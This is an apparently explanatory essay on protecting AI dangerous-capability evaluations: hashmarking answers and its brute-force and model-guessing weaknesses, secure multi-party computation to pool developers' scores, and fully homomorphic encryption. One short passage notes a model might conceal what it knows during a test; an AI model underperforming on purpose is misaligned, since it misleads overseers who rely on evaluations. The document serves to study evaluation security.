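Hashing can't protect multiple-choice questions even at the slow setting, because one core could recover the answers to all 200 in under 14 hours. A question with a million candidate answers is less safe than it looks in the table, because an attacker can split the list between machines. A thousand cores sharing about 100 gigabytes of memory would finish in 17 hours. At four cents per core-hour, that would cost about $670 for one answer. This price would deter a curious student but not a state, and perhaps not a well-funded group.

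Slowing the hash further increases the developer's computation by the same factor as the attacker's. With a million plausible answers, trying them all always takes a million times as much computation as marking one answer. A hashmark's security therefore depends on how many answers are plausible to whoever or whatever is guessing.

### Guessing with a language model

An attacker can use a language model to rank candidate answers and try the most likely ones first, or ask the model the question many times and try each answer it gives. A model that answers correctly 1% of the time does badly on the test, but 100 tries have a 63% chance of including the right answer at least once. Hashing all of them takes at most 100 minutes on one core, and any match shows which answer is right.

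Bricman concedes that the protocol has no defence against this beyond the salt and the slow hash, but offers two replies. One is that a hashmark only has to make the answers hard enough to recover that an attacker would rather get them some other way. The other is that a model which finds an answer after repeated tries partly knew it already. That may be true of the model, but it matters less for the person using it. A novice with 100 conflicting answers doesn't know which to trust, and could use the hashmark to find the right one for very little money. Bricman accepts that such confirmation would have some value to bad actors.

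The problem has probably grown since 2023. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reports that frontier models have passed its human-expert baselines and are still improving. As models improve, they can narrow a question to fewer plausible answers. Nobody can withdraw a hashmark once people have copied it, so its makers have to choose questions that will resist future models as well as current ones.

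Hiding which answers are right would help, but Bricman finds no easy way to do it. A cryptographic accumulator compresses a set of answers into one value, but anyone can still check whether a particular answer is in the set. A scheme that revealed only the total score would also fail, because an attacker could change one answer and see whether the score changed, much as withdrawing a question exposes the result on it.

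### Training, lying and drawing attention

Someone might also use a hashmark to train a model in the dangerous subject, rewarding it for each match. Bricman considers this worse than a leaked answer key, because the result could be a generally useful tool, but thinks the protocol discourages it because the model gets no credit for nearly correct answers and every check is slow. That argument is weaker now that developers routinely train models on right-or-wrong signals, and ten thousand checks at a minute each would take one core only about a week. The small number of questions is probably a bigger obstacle than the hashing.

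The protocol also assumes that developers and models are honest. A model might conceal what it knows, as it could in any test. A developer can announce any score it likes, so the minister's office in the biology case could not rely on the result. Bricman says hashmarking is useful only to those who genuinely want to understand models they have direct access to. He suggests zero-knowledge proofs that a particular model produced the score as a possible remedy.

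*P4Bench*, a paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a related system in which the problems are public and developers submit zero-knowledge proofs that their answers are correct. Anyone can check these proofs. The paper tests the system on discrete logarithms and on logic puzzles that ask which statements must be true for a formula to hold. A short calculation can check answers to both kinds of problem without an answer key, but no such calculation exists for most questions about growing a virus. A proof that an answer is right also doesn't by itself show that the model found it, since the developer could have used other software.

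The published questions are harder to defend. A question about why a certain step fails reveals that the step matters, and a list of 200 such questions could serve as a research plan. Bricman mainly fears that the questions would draw attention to the subject, and quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about an al-Qaeda computer. According to the passage, the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Visibly hiding the answers could make the subject more attractive.

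As a defence, Bricman suggests hiding the serious questions among many harmless ones. If only 20 of the 200 questions are serious, an attacker may spend most of their effort on the other 180. But this makes the score hard to interpret, because a model with 180 right answers might have missed every serious question, and one with 20 might have got exactly those right. Bricman thinks both cases may be extremely unlikely, though the first seems less unlikely if developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Some questions would be too informative to publish even with decoys.

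Another suggestion is to encrypt later questions with a key made from the answers to earlier ones, so that only someone who already knows part of the subject can read them. That would hide most of the test, but it would concentrate attention on the first few questions, and one misspelt answer could prevent a developer from decrypting the rest. Evaluators can also hide questions inside an enclave, as Trask and colleagues did in 2026.

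### Has anyone used it?

Nobody appears to have published a hashmark since Bricman's paper came out. *Towards AI safety infrastructure talk and outline*, from Bricman's company Straumli AI, describes hashmarking as the only idea on its list that the company was already using in practice, but gives no example. Open Philanthropy recommended a $400,000 grant to Straumli for a benchmark of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, and the short grant description doesn't mention hashing. Bucknall and colleagues cite Bricman's paper, but only to support the point that test questions on national security can themselves be harmful.

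One reason may be that few dangerous-capability tests have the right kind of answer. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI looked at the biological-risk evaluations in model cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Closed questions with automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Hashing could cover at most those shares, and less once multiple-choice questions are excluded. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, tests hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions, whose answers hashing can't protect. An evaluator could remove the options and ask for a short answer, but that would be a different and usually harder test.

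Other tests don't have a single right answer. *FUSE* also uses a written rubric to score how usable a model's harmful instructions are. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much models help beginners, includes coding tasks and a multi-step virology exercise alongside its multiple-choice tests. A grader needs to read the rubric and may give partial credit, whereas a hash either matches or doesn't. Hacking exercises often end with the model recovering a long random string. Agentic tasks that end this way can suit hashing because nobody can guess the string, although the string isn't dangerous knowledge.

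### How evaluators protect answers instead

In practice, evaluators rely mostly on restricted access and promises. Participants in the novice study agreed not to share the questions outside it. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions several benchmarks that SecureBio keeps private. *BioDisclose* (2026) tests whether models give away hazardous biomedical information. Its release plan makes public the scoring rubric, the overall results and cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 scenarios, with placeholders for sensitive details, and restricts access to the rest.

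Some benchmark makers encrypt their answers in a way that anyone running the test can undo. *QuArch* (2025), a harmless benchmark on computer architecture, stores its answers in encrypted files that the testing software decrypts only in memory. This helps keep the answers out of training data, but it wouldn't stop a user who wanted to read them. *QuArch* therefore also has a private set of questions, and a model must be tested on it before joining the leaderboard.

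A common alternative is to keep the answers on the organiser's own server. Developers submit their models' outputs, and the organiser marks them and returns the scores. *DEP* (2026), a protocol for running many benchmarks this way, also keeps the marking rules on the server. The organiser can limit the number of attempts, accept different spellings, give partial credit and correct mistakes in the key. But the developer has to show the organiser what its model wrote, which in a biology test may include working instructions, and everyone has to trust the organiser's marking. This still seems better than hashing for most dangerous-capability tests, since hashing protects only short, exact answers that even a good model can't narrow down to a few thousand candidates.

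## Adding up several developers' scores while each stays secret

Competitors have a harder time finding an organiser they all trust with their secrets. Suppose three rival developers have run the same dangerous-capability test and scored 41, 57 and 63 out of 100. A regulator wants to know the average, or how many scored at least 50, but no developer will show its score to the regulator or the other two. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets them work out the answer together. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) defines such a computation as secure if each party learns nothing beyond its own input and output. Formally, this means a party that knew only those two things could have made up messages indistinguishable from the ones it received.

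### Splitting each score into shares

The simplest form of MPC is additive secret sharing. The developers agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum (arithmetic modulo 1,000). Each splits its score into three shares by picking two at random from 0 to 999 and choosing the third so that all three add up to the score. Suppose Developer A's score is 41 and it picks 312 and 845. These add up to 1,157, which becomes 157, so the third share must be 884, because 157 + 884 = 1,041, which becomes 41.

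| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 312 | 845 | 884 | 41 |
| Developer B | 706 | 129 | 222 | 57 |
| Developer C | 490 | 951 | 622 | 63 |
| Total | 508 | 925 | 728 | 161 |

Each developer keeps one of its three shares and sends one to each of the other two developers over a private channel. It then adds the three shares it now holds and gives the regulator the total. The regulator adds the totals, 508 + 925 + 728 = 2,161, and keeps the last three digits, 161, which is the sum of the scores. Dividing by three gives an average of 53.7.

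Someone who obtained two of A's shares, 312 and 845, would still learn nothing about A's score, because each score from 0 to 100 fits exactly one value of the missing share. To count how many developers scored 50 or above, each developer enters 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, in place of its score, and the total here is 2. The developers could also send their shares to three independent bodies, which would add them. The scores then stay hidden as long as at least one body refuses to pool its shares with the others.

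### Adding encrypted scores

With elliptic curve ElGamal, the developers can instead post their encrypted scores where everyone can see them. Let d be a private key and X = dG the public key. To encrypt a score m, a developer picks a fresh random number r and posts two points:

(rG, mG + rX).

The second point has the same form as a Pedersen commitment, but here the holder of d can remove the mask. Multiplying the first point by d gives rX, and subtracting that from the second leaves mG. Anyone can add the three posts, point by point, without decrypting them:

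(r₁G, 41G + r₁X) + (r₂G, 57G + r₂X) + (r₃G, 63G + r₃X) = (RG, 161G + RX),

where R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃. Decrypting the sum gives the point 161G, and getting from there to the number 161 means solving a discrete logarithm problem. That is infeasible for a random 78-digit number but easy here, because three scores out of 100 can't add up to more than 300. The regulator computes G, 2G, 3G and so on until it reaches the matching point, or looks the point up in a table, as *Drynx* (2019), a system for computing statistics across several institutions, does. *Evaluating e-voting* (2016) describes the same method for counting encrypted votes.

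### Splitting the decryption key

Whoever holds the private key d could decrypt the three posts one at a time. To prevent that, each developer picks its own secret number and publishes the matching point, and they use the sum of the points as the public key. The private key is the sum of the secret numbers, and nobody ever holds it. *Sharing in a Trustless World* (2021) uses this method with two servers.

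The 19-point toy curve from earlier is too small for a total of 161, but it is large enough to count the developers who scored at least 50. Suppose the developers' secret numbers are 4, 7 and 5. They publish 4G, 7G and 5G, which add up to the joint public key X = 16G = (10, 11).

| | Reached 50? | r | First point, rG | Second point, mG + rX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 | 3 | (10, 6) | (7, 11) |
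| Developer B | 1 | 2 | (6, 3) | (9, 1) |
| Developer C | 1 | 8 | (13, 7) | (3, 16) |
| Sum | 2 | 13 | (16, 4) | (5, 1) |

Each developer multiplies (16, 4) by its secret number and publishes the result. A publishes (9, 1), B publishes (3, 16) and C publishes (13, 7). These add up to (5, 16). Subtracting this sum from (5, 1) gives (6, 3), which is 2G, so two developers reached 50.

If all three applied their secret numbers to A's first point instead, they would decrypt A's entry. Each developer therefore has to add up the posts itself and help decrypt only the sum. Developer C could also cheat at the start by waiting for the other two points, picking a number c, and publishing cG − 4G − 7G. The joint key would then be cG, and C could decrypt everything alone. To prevent this, each developer must first prove that it knows the number behind its point.

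A single developer's refusal protects A's score, but it also blocks the total. *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* (2019) uses a version based on Shamir secret sharing, in which any t of n key-holders can decrypt. For two out of three, someone chooses a line that starts at the private key, say 16 + 5x modulo 19, and gives the holders its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 2, 7 and 12. Any two values determine the line. The first two give the key as 2 × 2 − 7 = −3, which is 16 modulo 19. The holders can do this calculation on points, so they never have to reveal their values. However, any two of them can now decrypt a single developer's score, and whoever chose the line knows the key, unless the holders generated it jointly.

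### Farmers, employers and hacked companies

MPC had its first large practical use in January 2008, in a Danish auction of rights to grow sugar beet. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues) explains that farmers didn't want Danisco, the country's only beet processor, to see their bids, because it could use them when renegotiating contracts. Danisco wouldn't let the growers' association run the auction alone, because some contracts were security for farmers' debts to Danisco. So Danisco, the association and the research project each ran one of three servers, and each bid was split among the servers using Shamir's method. Any two of them could have combined their shares to read the bids, but none seriously suspected the others of cheating.

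Each of the 1,229 bidders gave the quantity they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, for a total of about 9 million numbers. The servers added up supply and demand at each price, then used about 12 secure comparisons to find the price where the two met. Comparing shared numbers is harder than adding them because it requires the servers to exchange several rounds of messages. The computation took about thirty minutes on three laptops, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*. Bidders traded rights to about 25,000 tons.

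The Boston wage-gap study is closer to the regulator's problem because it only required addition. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol with two shares. Each employer adds a random mask to its payroll total, then sends Boston University the masked figure and an encrypted copy of the mask that only the Boston Women's Workforce Council can read. The university adds up the masked figures, and the council adds up the masks and subtracts their total from the university's. With masks of 700, 250 and 480, the three developers' scores would reach the university as 741, 307 and 543. Modulo 1,000, these add up to 591 and the masks to 430, so the scores total 161.

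About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. The 2017 round covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*). The 2025 round covered 125,000 employee records from 101 organisations (Boston University, *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows*, 2026). Massachusetts has chosen Boston University to build a similar statewide system, and a new state law requires employers with 100 or more staff to submit wage data.

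Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, found that the project took two years to deploy, largely because the university had to win employers' confidence and design software for non-technical users. Each collection session lasts about two weeks. Some employers still asked the university and the council to sign non-disclosure agreements for data that neither could read. Lapets and colleagues think an enforceable agreement not to collude would have been more useful, since the employers' secrecy depended on the two bodies never combining the data they held.

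The nearest precedent for rival developers is MIT's SCRAM system, which seven large companies used to pool data on 50 security incidents that they would not have shown one another. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, each company then used its own secret key to help unlock only the combined answer. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the method as threshold homomorphic encryption, where "threshold" means the decryption key is split.

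### AI developers have not tried it

No AI developers appear to have pooled evaluation scores in this way. The best-known pilots of private evaluation each put a single model in an enclave rather than combining several developers' scores. These were the 2026 test by Trask and colleagues and an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on private evaluations, but NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) doesn't mention pooling developers' results.

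Developers share some findings directly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have voluntarily agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", including those related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that legal and technical infrastructure keeps the exchange confidential and within antitrust law, and doesn't mention MPC. These companies do worry about antitrust law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for an antitrust exemption modelled on the one that US law gives to companies sharing information about cyber threats. Sharing only an average might raise fewer antitrust concerns than sharing each score, but it wouldn't necessarily remove them.

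The technology is probably not holding developers back. Strand, Wiik and Lillevold (2024), in *Sikre beregninger fra kryptografi*, a report from Norway's defence research institute, judge MPC mature enough to use today, though little of it comes ready-made. A bigger problem may be that an average isn't what a regulator most needs. An average of 53.7 hides a model that scored 63, and a count of two shows that the line has been crossed but not by whom. Pooled scores would be more useful for tracking the industry from year to year or deciding whether a new rule is needed.

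### What the total gives away

MPC hides the inputs, but the total can still reveal them. In an example from Strand and colleagues, two coworkers who compute their average salary can each work out what the other earns. With ten coworkers, each learns only the average of the other nine. Developer A, knowing its own score of 41 and the total of 161, learns that the other two scored 120 between them. If B and C share their scores with each other, they can work out A's score exactly.

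Extreme totals reveal more. If the three developers' scores added up to 297 out of 300, each developer must have scored at least 97. If the count of developers scoring 50 or above were zero or three, everyone would know whether each developer had reached 50.

Requiring a minimum group size is only a partial remedy. In the Boston study, the server blocked the council from computing anything until at least five employers had contributed. But there are few frontier developers, and some publish their scores. If four of five do so, anyone can subtract those scores from the total to find the fifth. A company could also enter under several names to make the group look larger, unless somebody checks the participants' identities.

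Anyone can also subtract totals published at different times to work out a single developer's score, which is called a differencing attack. If a fourth developer joins and the total rises from 161 to 233, the newcomer scored 72. Even when the membership stays the same, if only one developer has released a new model since the last round, any change in the total is the change in its score. The regulator can fix the membership in advance and wait until several developers have new models, but then its figures will be out of date.

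Adding random noise to the total is a more general defence. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), which trains a medical model on shared data, notes that MPC does not prevent leakage from the released output and suggests pairing it with differential privacy. Under differential privacy, changing one participant's entry can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. A standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size equal to the most one entry can change the total, divided by ε.

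For scores out of 100 and ε = 1, the noise in the total averages 100 points. That shifts the average score by about one point with 100 participants, but by about 33 points with three developers, which makes the figure useless. Setting ε = 10 cuts the error for three developers to about 3 points, but the factor e^ε is then about 22,000, a very weak privacy guarantee. Counts need less noise because one developer can change a count by only 1, but with ε = 1 a true count of two could still easily come out as one or three. The regulator also can't keep publishing the same total with fresh noise, since anyone could average out the noise.

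### False numbers

A developer could enter 20 instead of 41, and nothing would show that the resulting total of 140 was wrong. It could also enter 941, which would give the regulator a total of 61 modulo 1,000, and only the cheating developer would know how to correct it. Honest mistakes can also make the total wrong. When nine companies used the Boston software in 2018 to add up their spending with minority-owned businesses, one had a figure above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. Lapets and colleagues rebuilt everyone's shares with a higher limit during the session, which revealed only that this company's figure was above the old limit. They warn that recovering from a wrong entry is often impossible.

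A range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two limits, would stop the entry of 941. For a score from 0 to 100, the developer can encrypt the score's seven binary digits separately and prove that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the score. This limits the score to between 0 and 127. Doing the same for 100 minus the score lowers the upper limit to 100. The Danish team worked out a different check on the size of bids but left it out because it would have slowed the system and because a cheating bidder would have had to write their own bidding program. AI developers could easily write such a program.

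A range proof shows only that a score falls within the allowed range, so a developer can still submit 20 when the true score is 41. In the MIT study, every company reported that it blocked unauthorised ports (openings for network traffic), yet attacks through such ports caused many of the costly losses. One of the researchers took this to mean that well-developed defences can still fail. Some of the companies' answers may instead have been wrong, which is hard to check when nobody can read them.

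Signed inputs deal with this more directly. An outside evaluator tests the model and signs a commitment to its score, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that its encrypted entry contains the same number. The total is as reliable as the evaluators, provided they all used the same test under the same conditions and no model deliberately underperformed. But an evaluator that tested all three models could average the scores without cryptography. Signed inputs are therefore worth the effort mainly when different evaluators, perhaps in different countries, have tested different developers' models.

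## Gentry's 2009 scheme and how computation on encrypted data works

Elliptic curve ElGamal lets anyone add encrypted scores, but it can't be used to grade an encrypted answer or run a model on an encrypted question, because those tasks also require multiplication. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any number of additions and multiplications. Cryptographers looked for a secure FHE scheme for three decades before Craig Gentry, then at Stanford, found one in 2009.

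### The loan company problem

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, posed the problem of computing on encrypted data soon after the invention of RSA. They imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial computer service whose programmers could read them. If the company encrypts the records, the service can still store them but can't compute the average loan, next month's income from payments, or the number of loans over $5,000.

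The paper gives the company four options. It could buy its own computer, or fetch the encrypted records and do the calculations in its own office. It could persuade the service to change its hardware so that readable data exists only briefly inside the processor, which is the idea behind today's enclaves. Or it could use a "privacy homomorphism", a type of encryption that lets the service calculate without decrypting.

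RSA already allows some computation on encrypted data. It encrypts x as xᵉ modulo n, and since xᵉyᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, multiplying two ciphertexts (encrypted values) gives an encryption of the product, but RSA has no similar rule for addition. Another of the paper's examples supports both addition and multiplication, but it is insecure. In a toy version, the company picks the secret primes 7 and 11, publishes their product, 77, and stores the number 30 as its remainders, 2 and 8. The service adds or multiplies the remainders modulo 77. But anyone who learns that this record is 30 can subtract the stored remainder 2 to get 28, and the largest number that divides both 28 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes.

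In the discussion printed after the paper, Rivest acknowledged that all its examples were probably vulnerable to attacks of this kind. In *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, Brickell and Yacobi later broke all four additive schemes from the 1978 paper, and needed only the encrypted data to break two of them.

Later schemes were secure but limited, according to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (Gentry, 2009). Several could add encrypted values, and ElGamal in its original form could multiply them. One could evaluate quadratic formulas, which allow only one round of multiplication. Another could run any computation, but its ciphertexts grew exponentially.

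With single bits, adding and multiplying modulo 2 are enough to build any computation of a fixed size. "Not x" is 1 + x, "x and y" is xy, and "x or y" is x + y + xy. Suppose a model's encrypted answer to a four-option question is the two bits a₁ and a₂, and the encrypted reference answer is k₁ and k₂. Then

(1 + a₁ + k₁)(1 + a₂ + k₂) modulo 2

is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. An additive scheme can compute each bracket but can't multiply them.

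### The four operations

An FHE scheme consists of four algorithms:

- KeyGen(λ) produces a public key pk and a secret key sk. The number λ sets the level of security, and 128 is a common choice.
- Encrypt(pk, m) turns a message m into a ciphertext c.
- Evaluate(pk, f, c₁, …, cₜ) takes a function f and t ciphertexts, and produces a new ciphertext.
- Decrypt(sk, c) recovers the message.

The scheme is correct for f if decrypting the output of Evaluate always gives f(m₁, …, mₜ), the result of applying f to the original messages.

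In addition to correctness, the definition requires compactness, which means that the size of the ciphertext Evaluate produces, and the time needed to decrypt it, don't depend on how complicated f is. Without this requirement, Evaluate could attach a description of f to the original ciphertexts and leave the recipient to decrypt them and compute f. A scheme is fully homomorphic if it is compact, correct for every f, and reasonably efficient. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry defines "reasonably efficient" as requiring the work of Evaluate to be at most the size of f times a polynomial in λ.

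The scheme must also be semantically secure, meaning that an attacker who chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one cannot tell which message was encrypted. Encryption must therefore be randomized, since otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext they received.

Rivest and colleagues thought comparisons would always be a problem. If a server can encrypt numbers of its choice and see which of two encrypted numbers is larger, it can find any secret number below a million in about 20 comparisons. FHE avoids this because the result of a comparison is itself encrypted. For the same reason, the server can't use a result to decide what to do next. It has to carry out both branches of every "if" and process every record, even when the answer depends on only one branch or record.

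### Computing with large integers

van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, describe a scheme that needs only ordinary arithmetic. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the sender picks random numbers q and r, with r small, and computes

c = m + 2r + pq.

The small part, m + 2r, is called the noise. It is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0. To decrypt, the key holder finds the distance from c to the nearest multiple of p and checks whether it is odd or even.

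With p = 1001, suppose the institute encrypts whether a model got each of three questions right.

| Question | m | r | q | Noise | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 37,048 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 52 | 8 | 52,060 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 24 | 13 | 24,037 |

Someone without the key can add or multiply these ciphertexts as ordinary numbers. Adding the first two gives 89,108, which is 89 × 1001 + 19. Since 19 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1, which matches 1 + 0. Multiplying the same two gives 1,928,718,880, which is 88 more than a multiple of 1001. Since 88 is even, the product decrypts to 0, so the model didn't get both questions right.

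This works because (pq₁ + n₁)(pq₂ + n₂) is a multiple of p plus n₁n₂. Multiplying ciphertexts therefore multiplies their noises, and the product is odd only if both noises are odd. Adding ciphertexts adds their noises.

But the noise must stay between −500 and 500, or the nearest multiple of p changes. Multiplying the product by the third ciphertext gives 46,360,615,718,560. The noise is now 88 × 13 = 1,144, but the key holder finds 143, because 1,144 is 143 more than 1001. Since 143 is odd, the result decrypts to 1, which wrongly means that the model got all three questions right, and the key holder cannot detect the error from the ciphertext.

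Addition increases the noise much more slowly than multiplication does. The institute could add 45 copies of the first ciphertext and still decrypt correctly, since 45 × 11 = 495, but adding a 46th would make decryption fail.

Real keys are far larger than 1001. Gentry suggests noise of λ bits, a p of λ² bits and a q of λ⁵ bits. With λ = 128, p has 16,384 bits, enough to multiply about 127 fresh ciphertexts together. But q then has about 34 billion bits, so one encrypted bit takes up more than four gigabytes.

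The random r protects the key. Without noise, the first two ciphertexts would be 37,037 and 52,052, and Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor would recover the key, 1001, in a few steps. Finding p from numbers that are only near its multiples is the approximate greatest common divisor problem, and nobody has published a fast method for solving it at these sizes. The key holder can also make a public key by publishing many encryptions of 0, which are near-multiples of p. To encrypt a bit, a sender adds a random selection of these and some fresh noise to it.

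### Refreshing a ciphertext

This integer scheme simplifies Gentry's original, which used ideal lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and in an ideal lattice the points also behave like polynomials, so they can be multiplied. A ciphertext is a lattice point plus a short offset that encodes the message, much as c is a multiple of p plus noise. Here too, computation makes the offset grow until decryption fails.

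Decrypting the message and encrypting it again would remove the accumulated noise, but the server doing the computation mustn't have the key. Gentry realised that the server could run the decryption procedure itself as an encrypted computation:

1. The key holder makes two key pairs, encrypts the bits of the first secret key under the second public key, and gives the result to the server.
2. When a ciphertext under the first key becomes too noisy, the server encrypts each of its bits under the second public key. The message now has two layers of encryption.
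3. The server uses Evaluate to run Decrypt on the encrypted ciphertext and the encrypted key.
4. The result is an encryption, under the second key, of the original message.

The decryption in step 3 removes the inner layer and its noise. Step 3 also adds noise, but the amount depends on the decryption procedure, not on how noisy the old ciphertext was. This refresh, called bootstrapping, lets the server continue computing if the new ciphertext has less noise than the old one.

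Gentry compares the method to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked boxes with built-in gloves. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key. The worker then unlocks the first box inside the second and carries on. This works only if opening a box takes less than a minute. Similarly, the encryption scheme must be able to evaluate its own decryption procedure and then at least one more addition or multiplication before the noise grows too large. Gentry proved that any scheme with this property can handle computations of any length.

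### Simplifying decryption

The integer scheme just misses that requirement. Its decryption rule is equivalent to checking whether c is odd and whether c/p, rounded to the nearest whole number, is odd, then outputting 1 if exactly one of them is. For the first question, c = 37,048 is even and 37,048/1001 rounds to 37, which is odd, so the bit is 1. The division is the hard part because it amounts to multiplying two very long numbers, c and 1/p. At λ = 128, some bits of the result depend on products of roughly 16,000 input bits, but the scheme can multiply only about 127 fresh ciphertexts together.

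Gentry's solution is to do most of the division before decryption. The key holder publishes a long list of numbers between 0 and 2, a few of which secretly add up to 1/p, ignoring multiples of 2. Whoever produces a ciphertext multiplies it by every number on the list and attaches the results, again ignoring multiples of 2 and keeping only a few digits. A toy list for p = 1001 and c = 37,048 looks like this:

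| Published number | Multiplied by c | Secret key bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618034 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 1.270999 | 1.97 | 1 |
| 1.094512 | 1.48 | 0 |
| 0.353000 | 1.94 | 0 |
| 0.730000 | 1.04 | 1 |

The second and fifth numbers add up to 2.000999, and subtracting 2 leaves almost exactly 1/1001. The new secret key is the column of bits. To decrypt, the key holder adds the two results it selects, 1.97 + 1.04 = 3.01, and rounds to 3. Since 3 is odd and c is even, the message is 1. Anyone can do the long multiplications in the open, so only the selection and a short addition have to be done under encryption, and the scheme can handle both.

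The list gives a hint about p, so the scheme's security needs another assumption, that an attacker can't feasibly find which few numbers in the list add up to a given total. Finding them is easy in a list of five numbers, but no one has published a feasible method for a long enough list.

### The encrypted copy of the key

The server needs an encrypted copy of the secret key to run the decryption in step 3. If each secret key is encrypted under the next public key in a chain, the published copies reveal nothing as long as the basic scheme is semantically secure. But a computation with d layers of operations then needs d + 1 public keys, and the key holder must choose the maximum d in advance.

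A single key pair is much more convenient. The key holder encrypts the secret key under its own public key, and the server reuses that copy for every refresh. This requires circular security, the assumption that publishing such a copy is safe. Ordinary security doesn't guarantee this, because someone could design an encryption method that works normally for every message except its own secret key, which it outputs in plain text. Gentry says that methods with this weakness tend to be contrived, and that for most schemes nobody knows an attack, but circular security is usually hard to prove. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-LWE and Security for Key Dependent Messages* describes it as one of the obstacles to turning a limited scheme into a fully homomorphic one. If the assumption were false, a developer running a test could use the published copy to decrypt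 every question.

### Learning with errors

Modern schemes rely on a different problem, learning with errors (LWE). *Efficient Fully Homomorphic Encryption from (Standard) LWE* (Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan, 2011) showed how to build FHE from LWE without Gentry's published list.

In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000 and the secret key is (1, 0, 1, 1). To encrypt the bit 1, the key holder picks four random numbers, say 271, 604, 88 and 953, and adds those that line up with a 1 in the key. The total is 1,312, which becomes 312. The key holder then adds 500 to represent the bit 1 (or nothing to represent 0) and a small random error, say 6, to get 818. The ciphertext is the four random numbers and 818. To decrypt, the key holder subtracts 312, gets 506, and rounds it to 500. Adding two ciphertexts position by position adds both the bits and the errors.

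Without the error, each ciphertext of a known bit would give an exact linear equation for the key. Four equations would usually be enough to find a four-entry key with school algebra, though a real key has hundreds of entries or more. With errors, that method fails because combining the equations also combines and magnifies their errors.

LWE uses a lot of space because it needs hundreds of random numbers to hide one message. Ring-LWE replaces single numbers with polynomials that have N coefficients, and replaces Xᴺ with −1 whenever it appears. A ciphertext is then two polynomials, c₀ and c₁, that can hold thousands of values, and one operation acts on all of them at once. However, the extra structure could help an attacker.

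To decrypt a Ring-LWE ciphertext, the key holder computes c₀ + c₁s, where s is the secret key, and removes the error. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives

(c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s².

The product has three parts instead of two, and would keep growing with further multiplications. The key holder therefore publishes an encrypted form of s², which lets the server turn the last part back into the usual two-part form. Even schemes that never bootstrap usually need this step, called relinearisation, so their key holders also publish material derived from the secret key.

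### The schemes in use now

Four schemes account for most current work, and most are named after their inventors' initials. This table matches them to different tasks, much as *PixCrypt* (2026), a paper on speeding up FHE, does. The table's last column adds examples from an AI evaluation.

| Scheme | Best suited to | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| BGV and BFV | Exact whole numbers | Counting correct answers |
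| CKKS | Approximate decimal numbers, thousands at a time | The arithmetic inside a neural network |
| TFHE | Single bits and very small numbers | Checking whether a score is above a limit |

Fan and Vercauteren developed BFV in *Somewhat Practical Fully Homomorphic Encryption* by moving an earlier LWE scheme to Ring-LWE. BFV keeps the message m well above the noise. Decryption gives Δm + e, where Δ is a large number and e is the noise, and rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ recovers m exactly if e is smaller than Δ/2. BGV instead puts the noise above the message, as the integer scheme does with 2r.

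CKKS lets the noise mix with the last digits of the message, where it acts like a rounding error. Cheon, Kim and colleagues, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, pair this with a step called rescaling. To multiply 0.73 by 0.50, CKKS might store them as 7,300 and 5,000, which noise changes to 7,303 and 5,002. Their product is 36,529,606. Rescaling divides this by 10,000 to restore the original scale, giving 3,653, which stands for 0.3653 instead of 0.3650. That is usually accurate enough for a neural network but not for counting votes or correct answers.

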